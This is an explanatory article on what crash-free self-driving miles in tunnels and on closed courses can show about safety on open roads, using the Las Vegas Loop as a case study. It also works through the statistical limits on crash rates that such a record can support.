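# Testing self-driving cars in tunnels and on closed courses: what the data can and cannot show about open-road safety

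## Closed courses, tunnels and claims of robustness

A closed course is a road or track whose operator decides which vehicles, people and objects are on it. Developers of self-driving cars use closed courses to test software before using it on public roads. Most closed courses are proving grounds. The tunnels under Las Vegas, where Teslas carry passengers along fixed routes, are a less common kind. If a car made several thousand trips through one of these tunnels without crashing, what would that show about how it would drive on a city street?

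Successful trips through a tunnel are good evidence about how that software performs in that tunnel under the conditions of those trips, but they show less about open-road safety than their number might lead a reader to expect. A city street adds children, cyclists, turns across oncoming traffic, heavy rain and other people's mistakes. If none of these occurred in the tunnel, no number of trips through it has tested the car against them. Failures in the tunnel are more informative about open roads than successes, because a car that drifts towards the wall of an easy tunnel probably has a fault that also matters outside, whereas holding its line shows only that it can handle easy conditions.

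### Who is driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, the software does part of the driving, and a human does the rest and supervises. From Level 3 up, the software does all the driving while it is switched on. A human must still take over on request at Level 3, but at Levels 4 and 5 the car can bring itself to a safe stop.

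SAE defines an automated driving system as hardware and software at Levels 3 to 5 that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, without needing a human to supervise. Supervised driving software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must watch and take over when needed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known example. Under the UN regulation on such assistance, published on EUR-Lex, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must monitor the road and the system permanently.

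The levels describe how designers divided the driving between human and machine, not how well a car performs in a test. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on. That person is still the driver, and is neglecting the role. Similarly, software designed for human supervision is still Level 2 even if the car completes a thousand tunnel trips with nobody touching the wheel. A high level also doesn't necessarily mean that a car can drive in many places. One of SAE's examples is a Level 4 fleet that works only on a closed campus, and a Level 4 car could likewise be limited to a single tunnel.

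During tests, a safety driver often sits in the car, ready to take control when the software errs. Each time the driver takes control is called an intervention. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) calls this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver" and covers training for the job, but only for tests of Level 3 to 5 prototypes on public roads. Supervising Level 2 software in a closed tunnel falls outside that guidance because of both the level of automation and the location.

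A crash record from tests with a safety driver measures the human and the software together. To assess the software alone, an evaluator also needs a record of the driver's interventions and some estimate of what would have happened without them. SAE International treats driving as a separate function from responding when the driving system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for, and the ability to do one does not imply the ability to do the other. Even a long run without interventions therefore provides no evidence of the second ability if the system never failed or left those conditions.

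### Where, how far and in what mix

The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, light, traffic) in which the developer intends a driving system to work. It might be traffic jams on motorways, or one neighbourhood in good weather. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the stated level of automation and domain as the developer's promise to the public. A claim of safety means little until the developer has stated both, because driving safely through a one-way tunnel at low speed is different from driving safely in a city at night.

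Exposure is the amount and mix of driving over which events are counted, usually in miles by condition. The amount matters because crashes are rare even for humans. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) reproduces older US averages from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is one reported crash in roughly 526,000 miles, so an ordinary driver would usually drive 10,000 miles without a reported crash. The mix matters as much. Those averages include motorways, junctions, storms and drunk drivers, so comparing them with miles in an empty tunnel would make almost any car look safer than it is.

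The distribution gap is the difference between testing and use in which situations occur and how often. These two kinds of difference need different remedies. A car's crash rate on a given road is the sum, over all situations, of how often each one arises per mile multiplied by the chance that the car crashes in it. If cars brake suddenly once a day in the tunnel and once a minute on the street, an evaluator who knows both frequencies can reweight the tunnel results, at least roughly. If cyclists never enter the tunnel, there are no results to reweight, and the tunnel data can't show how likely the car is to hit one.

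To call a system robust is to claim more than a record of safe past trips. It means that the system stays safe when conditions vary, including in ways nobody has tested individually. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish robustness, or stability when something changes, from domain shift, a difference between sets of data. People often confuse the two, but a system can be very stable under small changes and still encounter conditions unlike those it was tested in. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, add that robustness and safety need different tests. Testers probe robustness by making small changes and checking that the effects stay in proportion, whereas they have to use extreme values to test safety. Repeated trips along one route vary a little, for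 example in passenger load or dirt on the cameras, and they support a claim of robustness to those variations.

### Three settings that look alike

"Tunnel tests" and "closed testing" can refer to quite different places. A tunnel loop is a closed course of tunnels where vehicles repeat the same routes. A proving ground is a closed course where engineers run staged scenarios, which are planned traffic situations with controlled timing and dummy or robot road users. A public road tunnel is part of the ordinary road network and open to general traffic.

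| Setting | What it fixes | What it lets vary | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel loop | Route, road surface, lighting, who may enter | Spacing between cars, passenger load, wear and dirt | Cross traffic, most weather, ordinary traffic signals, outside drivers, and pedestrians except near stations |
| Proving ground | Road layout; path and timing of each dummy or robot | Whatever the tester chooses (speed, gap, angle), plus the weather on an outdoor track | Situations the tester did not think of; the reactions of real pedestrians and drivers |
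| Public road tunnel | Road shape, lighting, shelter from most weather | Other drivers: their speeds, lane changes, breakdowns and queues | Usually pedestrians, cross traffic and junction signals |

The tunnel loop and the public road tunnel both have concrete walls, artificial light and poor satellite reception, so a finding about cameras or positioning in one may well apply in the other. Their traffic differs, however. The loop is closed to outside traffic, like a proving ground, but it usually lacks staged emergencies, such as a dummy stepping into the road, because the operator of a passenger service wants uneventful trips. The loop is therefore a weak test, even over a large number of trips, because it lacks both the unplanned variety of a public road and the planned difficulty of a proving ground.

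### Three claims that the same miles may serve

"The car has driven this far without a crash" can stand behind three different claims.

The most modest claim is that the system works where it was tested. Trips through a tunnel are direct evidence for this, because the test conditions are nearly the same as the conditions of use. But the trips so far may not have included a fire, a stalled car or a person on the roadway, even if these could occur in the tunnel. The car may also change, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their survey that a software change can require new evidence.

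Another claim is that the system handles a listed situation, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. Ordinary trips seldom settle this claim, so engineers stage the situation. A pass supports the claim only if the situation required the car to respond. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it cross without slowing. When it crosses, nobody can tell whether it drove well or would have gone through regardless of the light. They call the resulting error false acceptance. Much of the driving in an empty tunnel has the same problem. The opposite error, false rejection, occurs when a car fails a test that no car with those brakes could have passed.

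Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs and found that most lacked at least one of two kinds of consistency: a program that copes with a hard version of a situation should also cope with an easier one, and a program that can complete a manoeuvre from the start should also be able to complete it from a point halfway through. For programs like those, passes show little about cases that were not tested. The result does not show that commercial systems share the defect, but a developer who wants to generalise from staged passes has to show that they do not.

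The largest claim is that the system is safe on open roads. It covers every situation within the operational design domain, as often as each occurs on the road, including situations that nobody has listed. Tunnel trips and staged passes can contribute to an argument for this claim, but neither is sufficient by itself. The danger is false confidence. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues use this term for what happens when a simulator is milder than reality and so misses failures that the real car would have. By the same reasoning, a physical course that is milder than the street can also mislead.

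### What caused the result, and does it hold elsewhere?

A test has internal validity if it shows what caused the result, and external validity if the result holds for other roads, cars or conditions.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) used a full-size Volkswagen on a 450-metre public street with parked cars, three curves and no lane markings. One of the systems they tested turned camera images directly into steering commands, and they had trained it on 150 runs along the same street. While the car drove at a fixed 20 km/h, they corrupted the images before they reached the software, using effects such as blur or artificial raindrops in up to five strengths. Under a distortion that imitates a view through rough glass, the car oversteered at the three highest strengths.

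The car, street, speed and software stayed the same while the images changed, so the distortion is the obvious explanation for the results. This gives the test fairly good internal validity, though not perfect, because the driving took place over several months and the daylight and parked cars presumably differed between runs.

The car reached the end of the street despite the strongest artificial raindrops, which showed that it could cope with them on a street where its software had been trained. That street had no intersections or pedestrian crossings, and the experiment does not establish how the car would perform on other streets.

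Results can fail to carry over from a recording to a moving car, even on the same route. Lambertenghi and colleagues had first applied the same distortions to a recording of the route and measured how far the steering commands strayed. On the recording, the raindrops looked about three and a half times as harmful as the rough glass (an average squared error of 0.80 against 0.23), but in the moving car the rough glass was more harmful. A steering error in a moving car slightly changes its position and therefore the next camera image, while a recording stays the same.

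Controlling test conditions tends to increase internal validity but reduce external validity. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) give the randomised experiment as the best-known example of this trade-off. Tunnel-loop tests often have weak internal validity too, despite their controlled setting. Thousands of trips without a crash could be due to good software, an alert safety driver, low speed or an empty road, and the record cannot show which unless someone varies these one at a time.

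Creative Wisdom's *Threats to validity of Research Design* reports that in 1963 the methodologists Campbell and Stanley called internal validity indispensable and said the question of external validity could never be completely answered, because one counter-example weakens a finding however many new cases agree with it. Cronbach, another methodologist, later objected to the implied ranking of internal validity above external validity. His objection has some force for a city deciding whether to admit driverless cars, since the city's question is entirely about whether results obtained elsewhere apply to its own roads.

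### Why developers use closed courses anyway

The first reason to test on a closed course is safety, because testing on public roads exposes other people to the failures the test is meant to find. *Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle Readiness* describes how engineers on an Ohio project tried a Level 3 prototype on a closed track before the project put such prototypes on rural public roads. Soft targets and robotic platforms stood in for other road users. When a car hits a foam pedestrian, engineers can learn from the failure without anyone being hurt.

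Closed courses also let engineers repeat a test. If a car brakes late on a public road, engineers cannot make the same van pull out again at the same speed. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has developed closed-course tools for repeatable tests with precise control over several moving objects at once. Repeating a test lets engineers check whether a repair worked. In an afternoon, testers can also stage a near-collision that a car on public roads might not meet for years.

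Li and colleagues rank simulation as the environment that gives testers the most control, followed by closed courses and then public roads. Realism runs roughly in the opposite order, so developers combine the three. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, described the usual cycle at a discussion recorded in Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*. Human-driven cars collect data from real traffic, engineers replay and multiply the difficult moments in a simulator, and the revised software goes back onto public roads for validation. Closed-course testing comes before that last step. By Fadaie's count, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had at the time driven 5 million miles on public roads and 5 billion in simulation, alongside closed-course tests.

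The proposed UN global technical regulation on automated driving requires virtual, track and real-world testing together, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also ensure that their test environments meet strict credibility criteria.

Some software will not work on a closed course unless its manufacturer cooperates. *Beyond the Proving Ground* (2026) deals with systems that change lanes for the driver, which manufacturers often restrict to selected highways. Outside testers without the manufacturer's cooperation have to test these systems on the highway.

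## The record of self-driving tests in the Las Vegas tunnels

The Vegas Loop is a taxi service that runs mostly underground. The Boring Company, a tunnelling firm that Elon Musk founded, built the system and operates it with cars from Tesla, where Musk is chief executive. The service began in 2021 at the Las Vegas Convention Center. The Las Vegas Convention and Visitors Authority, the public agency responsible for the centre, gave Boring its first contract and oversees the company's safety there.

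Public information about self-driving in the Loop comes from interviews with the authority's chief executive, Steve Hill, from statements by Musk and the Boring Company, and from a few reporters who took rides. We can use it to put together a chronology of the tests, but not to work out how often the software fails, because none of these people gives the number of miles or interventions.

### The tunnels as a test environment

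*Tesla self-driving cars are being tested in Boring Co. tunnels* (Mathews, 2025) describes the system Boring used for its first tests as two one-way tunnels side by side, each with a single lane. A car in them meets no oncoming traffic and has no other lane to move into. *Elon Musk's Vegas Loop*, a German reporter's December 2025 account for heise online, describes the tunnels as narrow, with asphalt surfaces and rather tight bends.

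In January 2026, Boring's president, Steve Davis, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the speed limit was 35 mph and that it would be 60 mph in a new pair of tunnels under Paradise Road, which lead towards the airport (*Boring Co.'s Vegas Loop's future build detailed by company president*). With the same brakes and tyres, a car needs nearly three times the distance to brake from 60 mph as from 35 mph, so a good record in the old tunnels would not by itself show that the cars are safe in the new ones.

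Davis put the fleet at 130 Teslas. One company runs them all, so a car in the tunnel normally follows another Loop car rather than an outside vehicle. The cars still have to wait for each other. *Tesla gets permit to test autonomous cars in Nevada* (Molla, 2025) describes a ride in which the car stopped at a red light underground, behind the only other Tesla in service.

Stations are less orderly than the tunnels because passengers walk up to the cars, load luggage and get out while other cars arrive and leave. In Human Transit's *Las Vegas*, a transit planner compares one station to a parking structure with three Uber cars lined up at the kerb. The Encore hotel's station is outdoors, by the entrance, so a car on that route has to cope with daylight as well as the tunnels' pink, blue and green lamps.

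Boring controls who may enter the tunnels, but some people get in without permission. *Elon Musk's underground transit system in Las Vegas is a magnet* (Mathews, 2024) reports at least 67 cases of trespassing between 2022 and autumn 2024, about two a month. Mathews counted them in Boring's monthly reports to the authority, which she obtained through a public-records request. In one case, a skateboarder got into a tunnel through a station, and staff had to tell the drivers to wait while they removed him. From the start of 2023, outside vehicles followed Teslas into stations or tunnels 22 times. A spokesperson for the authority said all of those drivers had come in by mistake and only one incident had led to an intrusion into a tunnel.

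These cases are the closest the Loop comes to the surprises of a city street. To try to prevent them, Boring and the authority installed licence-plate readers that shut the tunnel gate when a car with an unfamiliar plate arrives. All 67 cases happened before the self-driving tests began, so they show what can happen in the Loop but not how the software would respond.

### From promises to passenger rides

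Musk's stated goal was for Teslas to drive themselves through the tunnels at high speed. Human drivers operated the cars when the Loop opened in 2021, and Electrek's *Tesla self-driving is still not working in Vegas's single lane tunnels* (2025) reported that they were still doing so four years later. In August 2024, Hill hoped to begin "just lightly, using a driver assistance tool" by the end of that year but had no date for full autonomy, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New tunnels coming for Vegas Loop; autonomous driving on horizon* (2024).

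Boring seems to have met that first, modest target, though the news took months to come out. In August 2025 Hill told Mathews that tests without passengers had begun at the end of 2024. A Boring employee sat in the driver's seat as a safety driver, and the software was the standard version of Full Self-Driving available to any Tesla owner. Boring was therefore testing supervised driving software, not an automated driving system.

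In October 2025 Boring posted on X about "initial" Full Self-Driving tests between the convention centre and Encore. Musk replied that the Loop's Teslas "will be driverless in a month or two". Both posts appear in *Boring Company Testing Tesla FSD at Las Vegas Loop*, an article on the fan site Tesla North. The word "initial" is hard to reconcile with Hill's account, unless Boring meant the first tests on that route.

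Passengers began riding in self-driving cars the same month, but only between the convention centre's Central Hall and Encore, the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Boring Co. Vegas Loop* reported in November. The cars were labelled "Tesla Self-Driving Vehicle", and the safety driver told passengers as they got in that the car was self-driving. The SEMA trade show in early November, with more than 160,000 attendees, was the first major show where visitors could hail a self-driving car.

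Hill told the newspaper that the rides were no different from what people had experienced on open roads for years, and that they would become "really notable" only when Boring removed the driver. He gave no date for that. Musk's timeline of a month or two ended in December 2025, when heise online found that every car still had a driver, who steered by default.

Some Loop trips had by then started to leave the closed course. In October 2025 the Nevada Transportation Authority, a state regulator, allowed the cars to carry airport passengers along ordinary streets. Each trip could include up to 4 miles on the surface and had to run partly through the tunnels, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Boring Co. plans Vegas Loop airport rides in early 2026* (2025). Trips to the airport began in December 2025 and pick-ups there in January 2026, when Davis spoke of 50 rides a day. Hill had said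 in August 2025 that humans would drive on the surface. The main effect for an evaluator is that one ride can now include miles in a closed tunnel and miles on a public road, so a combined total does not accurately describe driving in either setting.

The 60 mph tunnels have taken longer to open than Boring expected. In January 2026 Davis thought they would open within a couple of months, and in September Hill expected a start within weeks. Boring applied for a temporary certificate of occupancy on 12 November. Focal News, a small local outlet, reported in *Boring Co.'s Vegas Loop Paradise Road Expansion Not Approved* (2026) that Clark County had still not issued one on 19 November. Up to that date, at least, there was no passenger service at 60 mph, with or without human drivers, and so no safety record for it.

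In September 2026, the Boring Company was "urgently hiring" drivers. It attached the job advertisements to a post promising to double the number of stations by the end of the year, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk's Boring Company has big plans for Las Vegas* (2026). By early December, the company does not seem to have announced that any cars were running without drivers. Meanwhile, Waymo, Zoox and Motional were carrying passengers without drivers on the streets above, according to KTNV's *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas* and The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

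### How far to trust Hill's account

Nearly everything known about the software's performance in the tunnels comes from an official's statements in one interview, not from measurements. In August 2025, Hill told Mathews that the tests had caused no scrapes or accidents and that safety drivers had "periodically" needed to take control.

Hill has an interest in the Loop's success. He awarded Boring its first contract, and he called the system the convention centre's highest-rated feature. He also does not run the tests, and he was unsure what Tesla did in them beyond supplying the cars and software. Someone in his position would probably hear about a crash, but he might well not know how often a driver corrected the steering. In his favour, he mentioned the interventions even though they reflect poorly on a project he supports, and he called full autonomy "a ways off" two months before Musk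 promised it would arrive almost immediately.

"Periodically" could mean every 5 miles, which would make the software unusable without a driver, or every 500, which might suggest that it needed only a few fixes. The lack of crashes is also hard to interpret without the distance driven, which Hill did not give.

Hill said the cars were "experiencing the environment" and finding difficult spots. He said the walls and bright coloured lamps together made "interesting but odd lighting" for Tesla's software, which relies on cameras, without the radar and lidar that most competitors use. He did not say that the lighting had caused the interventions.

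A separate observation suggests that the cameras, or the software that processes their images, had trouble in the tunnels. On an earlier visit, before the passenger rides began, heise online's reporter saw the car's display show oncoming vehicles, including trucks, in a one-way tunnel. Tesla says it has since fixed this. A human was driving, so the observation doesn't show whether the self-driving software would have braked for the nonexistent vehicles.

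Hill also considers the Loop "one of the easiest environments you're going to find" for developing a safe autonomous network, because it is closed and Boring controls it completely. Mathews's trespassing figures show that the control is not quite complete, but Hill is surely right about the traffic. This is consistent with his remarks about lighting, since a place can have easy traffic and still look strange to a camera, but the combination makes the results harder to interpret. Easy traffic would make the software look better than it would on a street, while odd lighting could cause faults that would never occur on a street.

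### Why the drivers are still there

The best-documented condition for removing the drivers is the authority's consent. Hill told Mathews that the timing would depend on when Tesla and Boring could show the authority that it was safe, and that the authority would probably bring in a consultant first. None of the coverage mentions a request from Boring or a refusal from the authority. Because consent requires showing that it is safe, this explanation also depends on how well the software drives.

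Other public bodies seem less likely to be the reason every car in the Loop has a driver. In 2026 the state regulator authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in the first year of its permit, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*. The approval has conditions and may not cover a service that Boring operates. ProPublica reports that Clark County can review Boring's audits and inspect the Loop "as deemed appropriate". Ben Leffel, who teaches public policy at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told ProPublica that the Loop could expand without the scrutiny that public projects get, which he called a major gap in oversight. Because the county oversees operations so lightly, it is probably not what keeps drivers in the cars, although it has delayed the new tunnels.

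Some evidence points to technical faults, but it is old or indirect. Hill's remark about interventions dates from August 2025, and Tesla may have improved the software several times since then. The phantom trucks appeared on the display of a car that a human was driving. A Loop driver expressed doubt to Molla in September 2025 that the software could cope in such tight tunnels. The driver knew the tunnels well, but this was an opinion from someone whose job was at stake.

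Electrek draws a much stronger conclusion, that if Tesla's software doesn't work in a single-lane tunnel without other road users, it won't work on surface streets. A failure in an easy place is a bad sign, but Electrek had no record of particular failures. It had only a delay, which can have causes other than bad driving, and Hill's statement that drivers sometimes intervened. The tunnels' lighting could also cause faults that matter little outside. Later events weaken the prediction, because by September 2026 Tesla had launched driverless rides in Texas and Florida while the Loop was still hiring drivers. The software also works in at least some tunnels. According to Molla, Tesla already sends cars autonomously through Boring's tunnels at its factories. Those trips presumably involve no paying passengers, so the company can accept a stalled car there more easily than in Las Vegas.

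Comments by both Hill and Davis support passenger comfort as a reason for keeping human drivers, but it is only a partial explanation. Hill said in August 2025 that convention visitors would need to become comfortable with the idea of self-driving cars before riders joined the tests. Riders joined two months later, and he then thought that an inattentive passenger might not notice who was steering. Davis plans to offer both self-driving and human-driven rides to cater to all customers, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. That would be a reason to keep some drivers, but it doesn't explain why Boring keeps one in the cars that already drive themselves, unless passengers object to an empty front seat. Neither man cites a survey of passengers.

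Station areas are a plausible explanation, though no direct evidence supports it. They are the part of the Loop most like a street, with people on foot, luggage and cars pulling out, and many of the trespassing cases happened there. But when Hill described the cars' difficulties, he talked about the tunnels' walls and lamps, and neither he nor Boring has blamed the stations.

Boring's expansion may explain the job advertisements of September 2026. The company was adding stations, planned to increase the fleet to 160 cars when the new tunnels opened, and was sending cars onto public streets, where Hill expected humans to drive. This expansion would have required more drivers even if the software had been working well on the one route where passengers could try it. The advertisements show that Boring expected to keep needing drivers in the near future, but they don't show the reason.

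The most likely explanation is that Boring had not yet given the authority the proof of safety that Hill asked for. Outsiders cannot tell whether the software was failing too often or the company had simply not presented enough evidence that it was safe.

### What a tunnel operator would have to publish

None of these accounts includes the miles the software drove, a breakdown of interventions by cause, the software versions, or the near misses during the tests.

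Boring publishes passenger totals, but they are a poor measure of self-driving. *Elon Musk's Boring Company raises $3B at $23B valuation, led by UAE* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Loop had carried more than four million people by September 2026. But Davis had already put the total at about 3.5 million in November 2025, a month after the first passengers rode in self-driving cars, so human drivers carried the great majority of those four million.

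Recent totals have the same weakness. During the SEMA show in November 2026, the Loop carried 127,566 passengers in four days. As Tesla Mag's *Vegas Loop* (2026) notes, Boring's announcements of such totals include neither the number of cars nor the share of automated rides. If each ride carried two passengers for one mile, the fleet drove about 64,000 miles with passengers on board. The published total would be the same whether the software drove 1% of those miles (about 640) or half of them (about 32,000).

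A minimal monthly report would contain the following.

| What to publish | Why outsiders need it | What is public about the Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the software driving, split into tunnel, station and public street | Without miles there is no rate of any kind | Passenger totals only |
| Who could take over: a driver in the seat, a remote operator or nobody | Shows whose driving the crash record reflects | A safety driver in the seat |
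| Each intervention, with its place, its cause and the likely outcome without it | Separates lighting faults from station faults, and real errors from a driver's caution | Hill's word "periodically", from August 2025 |
| Software version, and the date of each change | Miles under an old version may not apply to the new one | Standard consumer software in the first tests; no version numbers |
| Collisions and near misses, with a fixed definition of a near miss | Collisions are too rare to show much over short distances | No collisions up to August 2025, according to Hill |
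| Speed limit, gaps between cars, lighting changes and intrusions | Shows which situations the software met, and how often | The 35 mph limit; trespassing counts up to 2024 |
| The same figures for human-driven cars on the same routes | Shows whether the software does better or worse than the drivers it would replace | Some incidents, without miles |

The row on interventions would help most to explain why the drivers remain. Suppose an operator reported 10,000 miles with the software driving and 50 interventions, or one every 200 miles. If 45 happened at stations, where drivers braked for pedestrians, the software would have a problem that also matters on city streets. But the operator might only have to change a lamp if 45 happened under the same purple one on a single bend, and that finding would have little bearing on open roads. The average is the same in both cases, so a count of interventions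 alone would not be enough.

Boring already records part of this in its monthly reports to the authority, which cover technical issues, injuries, near misses and trespassing. Mathews obtained the reports up to 2024 through a records request. Those from the test period may therefore include near misses involving the software, and another request might obtain them. The mileage would probably have to come from Boring or Tesla, since Mathews does not list it among the topics the reports cover.

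## What accident-free tunnel miles can prove statistically

If the Boring Company published the mileage missing from the Vegas Loop's record, and the software had driven all of it without a crash, we could calculate an upper limit on the crash rate in the tunnel. We could not use that mileage to limit the crash rate on city streets, however many miles there were, without assumptions about how the two rates are related.

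### The limit after zero crashes

If a car has the same small chance, r, of crashing in every mile, independently of the other miles, its chance of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn). The usual upper limit on r is the crash rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. After a million miles without a crash, the limit is about 3 crashes per million miles.

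Statisticians call this a 95% confidence limit. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a car with a crash rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. To work out that probability, an assessor also needs to say how likely different crash rates seemed before the test.

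The best-known use of the formula is in a 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

| US benchmark in 2013, per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event to match it | Miles to measure a rate of this size to within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement on it |
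|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The shortest distances in the table are for cars that never fail during the test. The others are much longer because they allow for some failures, which real cars will have. Driving 11 billion miles would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement, while 5 billion would give an even chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the 5-billion-mile figure relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. But Kalra and Paddock use that approximation only where they expect more than 30 events, and at the rate they assume, 5 billion miles would involve roughly 43 deaths. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't depend on the approximation.

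The benchmark has changed little since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require about 272 million clean miles. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99, which would raise the requirement to about 303 million, since a self-driving car needs a longer clean record to match safer human driving.

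No tunnel operator is likely to reach such distances soon, but injuries are more common than deaths, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles. Suppose a hypothetical tunnel fleet has driven 500,000 miles with no injury crash. The upper limit on its injury-crash rate is 3/500,000, or 6 per million miles. American drivers in 2013 had 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, about an eighth of that limit. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have about a 68% chance of the same clean record, and one four times as dangerous would have about a 21% chance. Half a million miles is therefore too few to show that the fleet is as safe as an average driver, even if tunnel miles were equivalent to open-road miles.

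### Why the limit stays in the tunnel

In a 2016 post to the System Safety mailing list, Peter Bishop used RAND's graph to calculate that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show within a year that they crashed no more often than human drivers. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the miles count only if the cars drive them "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

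This matters because a car's overall crash rate combines its rates in every condition, weighted by their shares of road miles. If tunnel-like conditions make up 2% of those miles, then:

overall rate = 0.02 × rate in tunnel-like conditions + 0.98 × rate everywhere else

The hypothetical record limits the tunnel rate to 6 injury crashes per million miles. If the rate is the same in tunnel-like conditions on the road, which make up 2% of miles, those conditions add at most 0.12 to the overall rate. Driving ten times as far in the tunnel without an injury crash would reduce that maximum to 0.012, but it would still set no limit on the crash rate in the other 98% of miles.

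Two imaginary driving systems, A and B, both have 0.1 injury crashes per million miles in tunnels and 0.5 on ordinary stretches of road. They differ only at crossings, which make up 10% of road miles. A has 1 injury crash per million miles there, and B has 100, perhaps because it often fails to notice cyclists coming from the side. On the open road, A would have about 0.55 injury crashes per million miles and B about 10.45, roughly 19 times as many.

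Each system has the same 95% chance of driving 500,000 tunnel miles without an injury crash, so a clean record is no reason to favour A over B. An evaluator who thought beforehand that the car was twice as likely to be B as A should still think so afterwards. This would also be true after 50 million miles, or after a crash in the tunnel, because both systems crash there equally often.

A car uses the same cameras and brakes in a tunnel as at a crossing, so good driving in one place should make good driving in the other more likely. This expectation is based on knowledge of how the car works. Tunnel mileage alone cannot show how strong the link is, so someone has to establish that separately.

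### Reweighting the test miles

Importance weighting adjusts test results to match the mix of conditions on the road. Each test event is weighted by its condition's share of road miles divided by that condition's share of test miles.

Suppose a fleet drives 500,000 miles on a closed course, 90% of them in free-flowing traffic and 10% in stop-and-go traffic. It has 9 near misses in free-flowing traffic and 10 in stop-and-go traffic, or 38 per million miles overall. If road miles are split evenly between the two kinds of traffic, each free-flowing near miss should count as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each stop-and-go near miss as 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted total is 55, or 110 near misses per million road miles. The uncorrected rate was only about a third of that because the test included too little stop-and-go traffic, where near misses were more frequent. Engineers can also deliberately fill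 a test with aggressive traffic and then count each event for less.

The correction works only if a mile of stop-and-go traffic is equally dangerous on the course and on the road. It also requires some test miles in every condition. If crossings make up 10% of road miles and none of the test miles, the weight is 0.1 divided by zero, which is undefined. Leaving crossings out of the sum would amount to assuming they are perfectly safe.

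A clean record has the same problem. The highest open-road crash rate consistent with it occurs when all the remaining risk is in the condition with the fewest test miles relative to its share of road miles. The upper limit on the open-road rate is therefore 3 times the largest ratio of a condition's road share to its test miles. If the test has the same mix of conditions as the road, the limit is 3/n, which is why Thomas's condition matters. If crossings make up a 0.1 share of road miles and the fleet drove 1,000 of its 500,000 miles there, the limit would be at least 3 × 0.1/1,000, or 300 per million miles, and if it drove no miles there, there would be no upper limit.

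*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) models how manufacturers should schedule their tests, assuming that they test evenly across the operational design domain. The paper warns that tests favouring some scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions. A tunnel loop is an extreme case of such a test.

### Five hundred laps in a day

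The 3/n formula also assumes that trips are independent, which is doubtful even for claims about the tunnel itself. Trips on the same day involve the same lamps, similar dirt on the walls and, usually, the same software. If the software can handle the tunnel on Monday morning, it can probably handle it that afternoon, so the afternoon's trips add less evidence than the morning's.

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. They divide the sample size by a design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Suppose each tunnel trip is a mile long, and trips are grouped by software version and day, with 500 in each group. With a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. The hypothetical 500,000 miles then count as about 83,000 independent miles, and the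 upper limit rises from 6 to about 36 injury crashes per million miles. The higher limit is only illustrative, because statisticians devised the design effect for averages rather than for records with no events, and nobody has published a correlation for tunnel trips.

A correlation of 0.01 is strong for something as rare as a crash. It means that if one trip crashes, every other trip in the same group has about a 1% chance of crashing too. A new software version with a fault on one bend might produce this correlation. Extra laps on the same day would then add little information. 5,000 trips in a day would provide as much information as about 98 independent trips, compared with 83 for 500 trips, and no number of trips in a day could provide as much as more than 100.

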